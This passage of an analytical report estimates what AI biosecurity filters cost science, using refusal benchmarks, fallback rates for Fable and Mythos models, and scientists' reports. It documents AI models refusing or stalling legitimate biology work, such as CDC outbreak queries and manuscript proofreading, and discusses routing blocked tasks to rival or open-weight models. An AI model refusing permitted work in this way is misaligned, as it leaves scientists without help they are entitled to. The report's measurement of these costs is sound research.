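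7. Report ability with and without refusals. Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 50.3% of the tasks it attempted in *BioSecBench-Function*, the best result of any system. When Wang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, it fell to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 took first place with 44.1%. The first figure describes what the model could do for science without a restriction, and the second is closer to what a biologist gets from it.

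8. Keep some of the questions secret. A developer that knows the test can adjust its filter to pass it without helping anyone else. SecureBio holds back a set of unused questions to detect this, and LatchBio restricts access to its full set. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts, which lets anyone repeat the study but makes future scores easier to inflate.

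## Estimating refusals in real use

Wintermute and colleagues recorded refusal rates of 7% to 74% on routine biology tasks. A month before they published, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model triggered in under 5% of sessions, even though they blocked almost all biology. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of tasks that biologists chose for a test and the second is a share of all sessions with the model. Neither figure measures b, the share of a working scientist's AI-assisted tasks that a restriction blocks.

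### From a benchmark rate to a working rate

A benchmark usually gives every question the same weight, but a scientist asks some kinds of question daily and others twice a year. The correction is to weight the refusal rates, as in the example of the virology laboratory, but by type of task:

b = Σ (share of tasks of type i × refusal rate for type i)

The table applies this to an imaginary immunologist, with made-up rates.

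| Type of task | Share of her tasks | Refusal rate | Blocked per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and literature searches | 40% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Code and data analysis | 30% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 20% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Protein design | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 12.3 |

Her b is about 12%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type would give 22%, and one with only design tasks would give 60%. Design is a tenth of her work but accounts for about half of the blocks, so the estimate depends heavily on design's share of her tasks. If that share were 5%, with editing making up the difference, b would be about 9%. At 20%, it would be about 18%.

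Good data on these shares are scarce. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies universities, describes an older *Nature* survey in which only 31% of postdocs used generative AI for work, most often to edit manuscripts, write code, and find or synthesise articles. The survey predates agents that can run a whole analysis, so laboratory planning and design probably account for a larger share of use now. A two-week diary kept by a dozen scientists in the relevant field would be a better guide.

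Refusal rates depend on the subject of a task as well as its type. One contributor to *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, kept getting biosecurity warnings when asking ChatGPT to proofread a finished manuscript. An estimate may therefore need separate refusal rates for editing a virology paper and editing a paper on plant growth. Benchmarks can help if their designers label the tasks in enough detail. LatchBio labelled each of its tasks by biosafety level, class of organism, type of request and technical field. The gap between refusal rates for routine tasks and for concealed hazards widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3, so the overall average may be a poor guide for a laboratory that works only with harmless organisms.

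Weighting can't correct for every difference between a test and real use. A benchmark prompt usually arrives on its own, while a scientist's request may follow an hour of conversation and several uploaded papers, any of which could trigger a filter. Scientists also learn to avoid words that cause refusals, which lowers their refusal rate but takes time.

### The Fable 5 launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as the restricted Mythos 5.

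Such a low rate is compatible with a near-total block on biology, because biology is a small part of what people do with a general-purpose model. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology and the filter blocks 95% of them. The overall rate is then 0.04 × 0.95, or 3.8%, which is below 5%, but a biologist would get Fable's own answers in only one out of 20 biology sessions.

The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on biology's share of sessions. If the filter stopped 95% of biology sessions, and all fallbacks together affected fewer than 5% of sessions, then biology made up at most about 5.3% of sessions (0.05 / 0.95). If fewer biologists had used the product, the overall fallback rate would have been lower, even with the filter treating them the same way.

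Anthropic described the 95% figure as "early data", so it may reflect the customers who tried the model before its release. The early testers Anthropic names include the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose staff would have had little reason to ask about viruses. The figure also gives a one-line question the same weight as an agent's day-long analysis, because each counts as one session.

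Outsiders had difficulty checking these numbers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

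### The August update and later models

Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier on 7 August that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, but professional research and drug development still triggered them.

The next table extends the earlier example to show how this could happen. It assumes that 40 of every thousand sessions are about biology, and that 4 of those 40 are professional work that the filter always blocks. It leaves out fallbacks in other subjects.

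| | Sessions | Blocked at launch | Blocked after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biology | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| Other biology | 36 | 34 (94%) | 1.7 (5%) |
| Everything else | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 5.7 (0.57%) |

The average for biology falls from 95% to 14%, but the rate for professional biologists does not fall. Using 14% as b for a virology laboratory would underestimate it by a factor of about seven.

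Anthropic's published figures also limit how large the professional group could have been. After the update, about 15% of the original fallbacks remained. If all professional requests were still falling back and the mix of traffic hadn't changed, they made up at most about 15% of fallbacks at launch. Fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions, so professional biology would have been below about 0.75% of all sessions. This is only approximate, because one session can contain many fallbacks. Many biologists may also have stopped sending Fable their questions by August, so the traffic may understate how much they wanted to use it.

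Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios reported that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity. The biology figure matches the August one, so it most likely describes the same improvement measured from the June launch. A second cut of the same size would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks (0.15 × 0.15). Estimators should check which baseline a company means before combining its announced reductions.

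According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, professional biologists still encounter fallbacks on the November model. The swing in Opus 5.5's *BioTIER* results also showed that restrictions have not loosened steadily across Anthropic's models.

### What a developer can measure

Developers have the best data on blocked requests. Their logs record real requests in the proportions people send them, so the data need no weighting if the estimator can identify the right users. A useful log would record which filter fired, at what step, and whether the user tried again. Anthropic stores Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so reviewers have to draw their samples within that time. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after the launch, so rates are better than total counts for comparing periods.

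The most serious bias in logs is that they include only people who still use the model. Suppose 100 virologists each bring ten tasks a week to a new model. The filter blocks one task in ten for 60 of them and five in ten for the other 40, so 26% of all tasks are blocked. If those 40 stop using the model, the rate in the logs will fall to 10%, even though the filter has not changed. Comparing each user's later activity with their first few weeks would reveal some of this loss, but it would miss scientists who heard about the filter and never signed up.

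Logs also don't show whether a blocked request was legitimate. To estimate how many were, a developer can ask experts to relabel a random sample of blocked requests. The experts also need to see a sample of the requests that got through, because the formula for scientific cost uses b, the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, rather than the share of blocks that were mistaken. Suppose a filter blocks 600 of 10,000 biology tasks, and experts judge 190 of a sample of 200 blocked tasks to be legitimate. That implies the filter blocked about 570 legitimate tasks in total. If nearly all of the 9,400 unblocked tasks are legitimate too, b is about 570 / (570 + 9,400), or 5.7%, even though about 95% of the blocks were mistaken.

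The instructions to the experts strongly affect the result. If the experts check only whether each block followed the developer's rules, they will find few errors, because Anthropic's rules deliberately cover professional virology. It would be better for them to judge separately whether the request falls under the rules and whether a scientist would plausibly make it as part of lawful work. A dangerous user with a convincing story will sometimes fool the experts. This hardly affects b, since such users are rare, but it would greatly affect an estimate of how much risk the filter removes. Reviewers from outside the company would make the result more credible, although customers may object to strangers reading their unpublished research.

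A developer can also run a classifier silently, so that it scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked while users get their answers as usual. The developer can then try several thresholds on the same requests and see how each task continued after the point where it would have been blocked. The estimator should count tasks with at least one flag, not total flags, because a single long task can produce dozens of them.

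Silent running, in which a classifier records what it would block without blocking it, is hardest to use on the strongest models, where the results matter most. A developer that fears its strongest model could help a weapon maker won't switch off the live filter for the public to take a measurement. It could run the new classifier on traffic to a weaker model or from vetted scientists, but people may ask a weaker model easier questions, and vetted scientists probably do more specialised work than most. It could also run the new classifier behind the existing filter, but a task that the filter stops at the second step never reaches the tenth, where the new classifier might have fired. None of these tests would show how scientists respond to being blocked by the new classifier.

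### Surveys of scientists

Surveys can reach people who have stopped using a model or never started, and they can cover several providers at once. However, no published survey appears to have asked life scientists how often AI models refuse their requests. The closest ones measure adoption and attitudes.

| Survey | Sample | Main subject | A reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioInformatics, published June 2025 | 408 scientists and researchers worldwide | Use of AI and trust in it | 87% used AI for research tasks at work |
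| BioLiterate, February to March 2026 | 115 biomedical professionals in the US, Europe and India | Adoption, confidence, concerns and unmet needs | Nearly two-thirds used AI or experimented with it in daily work |
| *Nature*, published June 2026 | 1,907 scientists | Attitudes to AI | 63% thought the risks of using it on data and literature outweighed the benefits |

The first two rows come from *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in Life Science* (2025), by the market research firm BioInformatics, and *The State of AI in Bio 2026* (2026), by BioLiterate. The news site BizPac Review (2026) reported the *Nature* results. These surveys can help estimate N, the number of users, though the gap between 87% and two-thirds suggests that the result depends on who responds and how the question defines use. All three surveys collected responses before or around Fable 5's launch, so they could not have measured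 its effects.

The *Nature* results also suggest a problem for future surveys about refusals. Almost 48% of respondents felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive, while nearly 60% thought they would fall behind without it. Scientists who dislike AI may use it too little to encounter many refusals, while those who feel forced to use it may remember every refusal. Asking whether refusals are "a problem" would mix these feelings with experience. It would be better to ask how many biology tasks respondents took to an AI model in the past five working days, how many of those tasks the model refused or passed to a weaker model, and what happened next. The survey should include a separate question for people who have stopped using a model because of refusals.

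Even a well-worded survey will miss some blocks, because scientists often can't tell a deliberately vague answer from a poor one. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If 30% of 115 respondents reported a block in the past week, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. If only ten of them were virologists, the margin for that group would be about 28 points, which is too wide to be useful. A survey meant to inform access policy should recruit extra people from the most restricted fields, for instance from the membership lists of virology and toxicology societies, and weight the results afterwards.

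### Reports from the field

Without a suitable survey, most evidence about daily use comes from interviews and complaints. The most systematic source is *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. NTI reports that its interviews "suggest that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use" of AI agents in computational biology. NTI has little reason to exaggerate the burden of safeguards, given its mission, but "often" can't be turned into a rate.

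The same is true of Patrick Boyle's remark about his daily frustration with AI for bioengineering. He made it in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so it concerns earlier models with supposedly narrower filters. Daily frustration is also compatible with a fairly low b. If a bioengineer makes 20 requests a day and each has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, the filter will block at least one on 64% of days (1 − 0.95²⁰).

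The OpenAI forum thread is more specific about what people were doing. One biomedical researcher left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight before a deadline in August, and it stopped with a biosecurity warning. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates. A diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check at every turn and occasionally censored harmless requests. An immunology PhD student in the US, who considered ChatGPT better than its rivals at following instructions, felt "limited for half of my work".

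People who post in a thread with "censoring" in its title are not a random sample, and nobody can verify their accounts or count the biologists who had no trouble. The student's "half" is an impression. It might refer to hours, projects or requests, and it may include work that the student no longer tries to do with ChatGPT. Still, the posters describe losses that a refusal count would miss, such as hours of unattended work lost overnight and delays from constant extra checks. An estimator can also test the specific requests. Sending the enterovirus question to several current models ten times each would show within an hour whether the block is real and repeatable.

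The most serious report is that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. It appears in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The article does not give the number of researchers, the task, the model or the length of the delay.

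The dates don't show which model was involved. The first patient fell ill on a cruise ship in early April, and testing identified hantavirus on 2 May (Fortune, 2026). The CDC was still reporting on its response on 24 June, two weeks after Fable 5's launch (*Transcript*, 2026). If the researchers were using Fable, the block was a predictable result of a policy that Anthropic loosened in August. If they were using an earlier Claude model, even the narrower filters were stopping public health work. The second possibility is plausible because one user reported a similar problem in May, before Fable 5's launch. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user said that Claude answered questions about the virus itself but flagged the chat when asked about developing a vaccine.

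A single such episode adds almost nothing to b, because a few researchers' blocked requests are a tiny share of millions. It belongs with the rare, large losses, and estimating its effect requires knowing whether the block delayed any decision about the outbreak. The CDC could find this out from its own records by checking what the researchers asked for, how long they went without an answer, and what they used instead.

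## Valuing a blocked task

When a filter blocks a task, the scientist loses the difference between what the best model would have given her and what she gets instead. This loss is v in the formula for scientific cost. The figures developers publish for the total value of AI help are suitable for v only when the scientist ends up with no AI help at all.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

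The most direct way to measure the loss is to run the same model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's pairs of public Fable and restricted-access Mythos models allow this comparison because both versions in a pair have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Any difference in their scores therefore comes from the safeguards or from chance.

Anthropic listed separate scores for the September pair on only one of its main benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long tasks at a computer's command line. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Some of the tasks involve computational biology, but Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity filters. The clearest published difference between the two versions is therefore in coding rather than biology.

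An average gap like this also understates the loss on the tasks that the filters affect. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on an older version of the benchmark, and attributes the gap to safety refusals on 20.9% of Fable's trials. If so, the filters lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points on those trials (3.7 / 0.209) and made no difference on the rest. The 18-point figure is the right one for v because the formula already multiplies by b, the share of tasks blocked, so using 3.7 points would count b twice.

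The loss also depends on what happens after the filter flags a request. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but software that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless its developer had switched on the fallback. Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the loss was about one point with the fallback and about 39 points with refusals. The loss with the fallback may be small partly because the test is easy. Anthropic considers GPQA saturated, meaning that the best models have little room left to improve. Even so, two biologists who ask the same question could have very different losses if one uses the app and the other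 uses her laboratory's own software.

Comparing blocked tasks with unblocked ones is less reliable. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder or easier than the others, so the 5.2-point difference does not measure the loss from diversion. Finding out how the unrestricted model would do on the diverted tasks would have required testing Mythos 5, which outsiders could not do.

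Anthropic hasn't published separate life science scores for Fable 5.1, but it has published scores for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Opus 5 answers when Fable's biology filter is triggered, so the difference between the two models' scores approximates the performance lost in a fallback.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Loss from fallback, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | 9.1 |
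| Mapping gene activity within tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% | 5.1 |
| Generating protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | 3.5 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 49.3% | 47.7% | 1.6 |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 61.9% | 60.6% | 1.3 |
| Ranking protein designs | 49.3% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| Data problems that experts solved | 90.3% | 91.4% | −1.1 |
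| Extending published protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data problems that experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

The average loss is only 1.4 points, and the fallback model did better on three of the ten tests. So a scientist whose request goes to Opus 5 probably loses little on much ordinary life science work. The loss is largest on troubleshooting protocols, which almost every laboratory has to do.

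The gap may be wider on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks that scientists drew from real research in several fields. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on it and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, with a standard error of about four points each. This difference is far larger than any in the table, but it covers all the sciences, and Anthropic gives no separate result for biology. The gap can also change quickly. In the benchmark's first results, Opus 5 scored higher than the earlier Fable 5 in every field except mathematics, so a biologist diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have got better help from Opus 5.

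These comparisons all hold only if the fallback model answers. Opus 5 also has filters, and Wang and colleagues found that it refused 17% of their biology tasks in Anthropic's software. For those tasks, the loss is the full value of the help unless the scientist can turn to another model.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life science model for approved organisations. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 63.2% on a test of how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from. Rosalind had extra training in biology and was also trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so the 7.4-point gap overstates what GPT-5.5 loses to its restrictions. It is a reasonable measure of what a scientist loses when OpenAI denies her access to Rosalind. Virologists may lose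 less, because virology troubleshooting was the one risk-related test on which Rosalind scored below GPT-5.5.

### What the strongest models add to laboratory work

Benchmarks test models on problems with known answers. A few experiments have checked a model's work in the laboratory, most often by having it design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, so finding a binder is an early step in developing a drug.

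Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude models designed binders for 15 targets by running specialised, publicly available design software. The models worked for 24 or 48 hours with almost no human help, on a job that can take a specialist weeks. Adaptyv Bio, one of two outside laboratories that tested the designs, reports that 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) bound their targets. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a hit rate of nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets. Anthropic compares both results with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

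That typical rate comes from a public database of other people's designs for other targets, some of which may have been harder. Success rates vary widely by target, from zero to 90% in Anthropic's first campaign, so it is fairer to compare results on a single target. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of the designs by an earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an open competition. But the entrants presumably varied in skill and computing power, whereas Anthropic gave the model up to 2,500 hours on high-end chips for each target.

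The campaign's most useful comparison for estimating the cost of a restriction is between two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which was Fable 5's original fallback. Both worked under the same conditions, with 48 hours to design binders for all their targets at once. Suppose a laboratory wants ten working binders, and each design costs $200 to make and test.

| Designer | Hit rate | Designs needed | Testing cost |
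|---|---|---|---|
| Typical campaign | 12.5% | 80 | $16,000 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.6% | 44 | $8,850 |
| Mythos Preview | 26.7% | 37 | $7,490 |

Mythos Preview saves about $8,500 in testing over a typical campaign, but a scientist who has to use Opus 4.8 instead loses only about $1,400 of that saving. She still saves weeks of specialist time, because Opus 4.8 also did the work unattended. For one target, TNFα (the inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks), she would be better off, because Opus 4.8 designed binders for it and Mythos Preview failed.

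*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them. The cost of making one test protein fell by 40% from the best published figure. A laboratory that spends $20,000 a year on such reactions could save $8,000 if the result carries over to its own proteins. The robots contributed to the saving, and the study did not include a weaker model, so the 40% doesn't measure how much a laboratory would lose by falling back on one. Scientists whose model refuses to help can still use a recipe once it is public.

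Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic reported the binder results itself. The outside laboratories make the count of successful designs trustworthy, but Anthropic chose most of the conditions, including the targets and the amount of computing. Anthropic or OpenAI also produced all the life science scores above, many of them on private tests. A developer gains from showing that a restricted model is very useful when it sells access to that model, and from showing that the public version is nearly as good when it is defending its safeguards.

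### Experts and novices

Controlled studies comparing people with and without AI have mostly recruited novices, because they were designed to measure the risk of misuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

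The multiple of four cannot apply to most working scientists, because someone who already answers 40% of the questions correctly can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. The study had no group of experts with AI, so it can't show how much they would gain. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. This suggests that benchmark scores may overstate what people lose from a block, since a scientist who gets only part of a model's ability loses only part of the gap between two models.

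Gains on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. Both trials used models from 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

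The closest evidence on experts comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams that included specialists in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent test of Opus 5.5. The 6.6-day difference is only a rough indication of what an expert loses by having to use the weaker model, because it rests on graders' guesses and no team worked unaided. The reports also scored no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving three weeks on a plan that probably wouldn't work is worth much less than three weeks of successful research.

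### AI use and scientists' output

Studies of publication records cover far more scientists than any experiment does. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. AI here includes older machine learning methods, going back decades, as well as chatbots.

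Much of that difference may have existed before the scientists used AI. Productive scientists tend to have more money, more students and more reason to try new tools, so they adopt AI first. Suppose early adopters used to publish six papers a year while other scientists published three, and AI raises the adopters' output to seven. They would then publish 2.3 times as many papers as the others, although AI increased their output by only 17%.

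*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by measuring how scientists' output changed after their writing first showed signs of AI use, compared with similar scientists whose writing showed none. On bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, adopters' output rose by more than 50%. The comparison accounts for adopters who were always more productive, but not for any who started using AI because they had several papers ready to write up. Their output would have risen anyway, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

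Even a perfect estimate of this kind would be a poor guide to v. Help with writing can raise the number of papers without changing the underlying research, and biology filters usually leave that help available. They mostly block other kinds, such as designing proteins and troubleshooting experiments. Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrowing in the range of topics scientists studied, so more papers may not mean a proportional gain in knowledge.

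### Hours, money and delay

A difference in test scores becomes a number of hours once the estimator knows how long the task takes by hand:

hours lost per blocked task = (success rate of the best model − success rate of the substitute) × hours to do the task by hand

Mythos 5.1 scores 70.2% on protocol troubleshooting, and Opus 5 scores 61.1%. If solving the problem by hand takes eight hours, falling back to Opus 5 loses the scientist 0.091 × 8, or about 0.7 hours. An outright refusal with no substitute loses 0.702 × 8, or about 5.6 hours. If an hour of the scientist's time costs $75, including overheads, the losses are about $55 and $420.

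Both figures change if a scientist wastes four hours on each wrong answer before she notices. The time lost by using the fallback rises to about 1.1 hours (0.091 × 12) because it makes more errors. The time lost to a refusal falls to about 4.4 hours, because Mythos would have given her a wrong answer 29.8% of the time, and a refusal spares her the hours she would have wasted on it.

The formula doesn't work for tasks that nobody could do by hand. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, models solved many problems that a panel of human experts had failed to solve. The loss from blocking such a problem is the value of the answer, which can't be measured in hours.

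For routine tasks, the estimator still has to decide which hours to count. In a test by Anthropic, Opus 5 analysed two sets of measurements from one chemical sample in 23 and 19 minutes, and its results closely matched a contract laboratory's. Anthropic says a chemist usually spends half an hour to an hour on such an analysis. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for each measurement of the first type, and its finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The saving could therefore be minutes of labour or days of waiting. A count of working hours should include the minutes, while the days matter only if someone needed the result to continue. A chemist blocked from using Fable could still have had this analysis done, because Opus 5 is available to everyone.

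The delay caused by a blocked task can cost much more than the scientist's lost time. Its expected cost is roughly the yearly benefit of the finished result, multiplied by the chance that the project succeeds and by the delay in years. Suppose that a successful drug would be worth $50 million a year to patients, that an early project has a 1% chance of producing one, and that a block sets the whole project back two weeks. The expected loss is $50 million × 0.01 × 2/52, or about $19,000. If the benefits would begin ten years from now, discounting them at 3% a year reduces the loss to about $14,000. Two weeks of the scientist's time at $75 an hour would be worth $6,000, and she may be able to spend that time on something else.

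A block usually delays a project by less than it delays the blocked task. Making and testing a protein in the laboratory still takes weeks, however quickly a model designs it. If the testing laboratory's next free slot is a month away, a scientist who loses a week at the design stage may not finish the project any later. Anthropic acknowledges that policy and operational bottlenecks, more than scientific ability, hold up many parts of drug development. An estimator should therefore ask which step the project was waiting for before estimating how long a blocked task delayed it.

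### Why an average loss misleads

A small average gap between two models can hide a very large gap on a few tasks. On about two-thirds of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. A scientist who has to use a weaker model will therefore probably notice no difference most of the time, but occasionally the weaker model will fail at something the stronger one does reliably.

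The value of tasks is uneven too. Suppose that 1,000 blocked tasks fall into three groups.

| Blocked tasks | Hours lost on each | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.2 | 180 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 |

The average loss is about 2.7 hours, but the typical scientist loses 12 minutes, and five tasks account for three-quarters of the total. A random sample of 100 of these tasks has about a 60% chance of missing all five, which would give an estimated average of around 0.7 hours, a quarter of the true figure. If the sample included one of the five, the estimate would be more than four hours.

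Looking directly for the blocks that caused the largest losses is cheaper than enlarging the random sample, though a larger sample also helps. Survey researchers can ask each scientist about her most recent block and the one that caused the largest loss in the past year. Interviewers can then check the largest claims against project records. The estimate should include the median and average loss per block, and the share of the total loss that comes from the 1% of blocks with the largest losses. If that share is high, most of the effort should go into checking those blocks.

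The blocks that do the most harm to science may look unimportant to the people who encounter them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code of seven openly available biology models to run up to 2.5 times as fast, cutting the estimated computing cost of some large analyses by 30–60%. The work took days, when a team of engineers would normally need weeks. Counting only the engineers' time, blocking the task would have cost a few weeks of salaries. But Anthropic plans to release the faster code, and biologists may run such models thousands of times in a single experiment, so most of the loss would have fallen on other laboratories.

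## Allowing for workarounds

When a filter blocks a task, the scientist can take it to another provider, an older model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. She can also ask a colleague, do the work by hand, or drop it. Her choice largely determines how much she loses. People who intend harm can use some of the same substitutes, so these also affect how much safety the restriction provides.

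### What scientists do after a block

No survey appears to have asked scientists how they respond to blocks, so the figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Tasks, of 100 blocked | Hours lost on each | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival provider's model | 45 | 0.3 | 13.5 |
| Open-weight model | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Older model | 15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Colleague | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| By hand | 15 | 6 | 90 |
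| Task dropped | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All responses | 100 | | 176 |

The average loss is about 1.8 hours. Assuming that everyone did the work by hand would give an estimate of 6 hours, more than three times the true figure, while assuming that everyone switched to a rival model would give 0.3 hours, about a sixth of it. Only 15 scientists in 100 work by hand, but they account for half the loss, so a survey needs to measure that group accurately.

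If only the rival's model counts as an adequate substitute, the formula for scientific cost has w = 0.45, s = 0.3 hours, and an average v of about 3 hours. The hours counted for a colleague's help have to include the colleague's own time.

We can often put an upper limit on the value of a dropped task. If a scientist could have done the task by hand in six hours and chose not to, she probably thought it was worth less than six hours of her time. This limit doesn't apply if she had no other way to do the task, and it leaves out the answer's value to anyone else.

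Researchers can often get a blocked task answered by switching providers, since Google's and xAI's models refused far fewer of Wang and colleagues' biology tasks than OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. But the effort of switching is harder to justify for people who are blocked less often. If it takes ten hours to get an employer's approval for a second provider and learn to use it, that adds three minutes per blocked task for a virologist with 200 a year, but two hours per task for a hospital scientist with five. The hospital scientist may reasonably decide not to switch.

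### How good open-weight models are as substitutes

In the most detailed comparison, by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human DNA from patient samples. The method uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open the human cells. Quick, who wrote the question and graded the answers, asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best with a lot of salt. Three of the models answered at two effort settings.

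| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% | 85% | $0.61 and $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% | 85% | $0.04 and $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% | 75% | $0.30 and $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | 70% | No such setting | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested | $0.02 |

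The open-weight models beat Opus 5 only at their maximum setting, which Constantinides and Quick did not try on Opus 5. At the high setting, Opus 5 tied for first place, though "high" may mean different things at different companies. DeepSeek's grade rose by 25 points between settings, but some of that could be luck because there was only one answer per setting. The post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from Quick while he graded.

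The single question also favoured substitutes. It asked for a review of published studies, and every model got the facts right. The grades differed mainly because some models handled conflicting evidence better than others. The models might differ much more on a two-day protein design campaign. The whole comparison cost $4.59, so repeating it with 100 questions of different kinds would cost only about $460 in model fees, but an expert would have to grade some 800 answers.

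Broader comparisons measure how many months open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. In July, SecureBio put the gap at about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, from 3 December. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day each day until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so researchers whose employer forbids Chinese models face almost twice the gap.

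Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. None of these figures is specific to biology.

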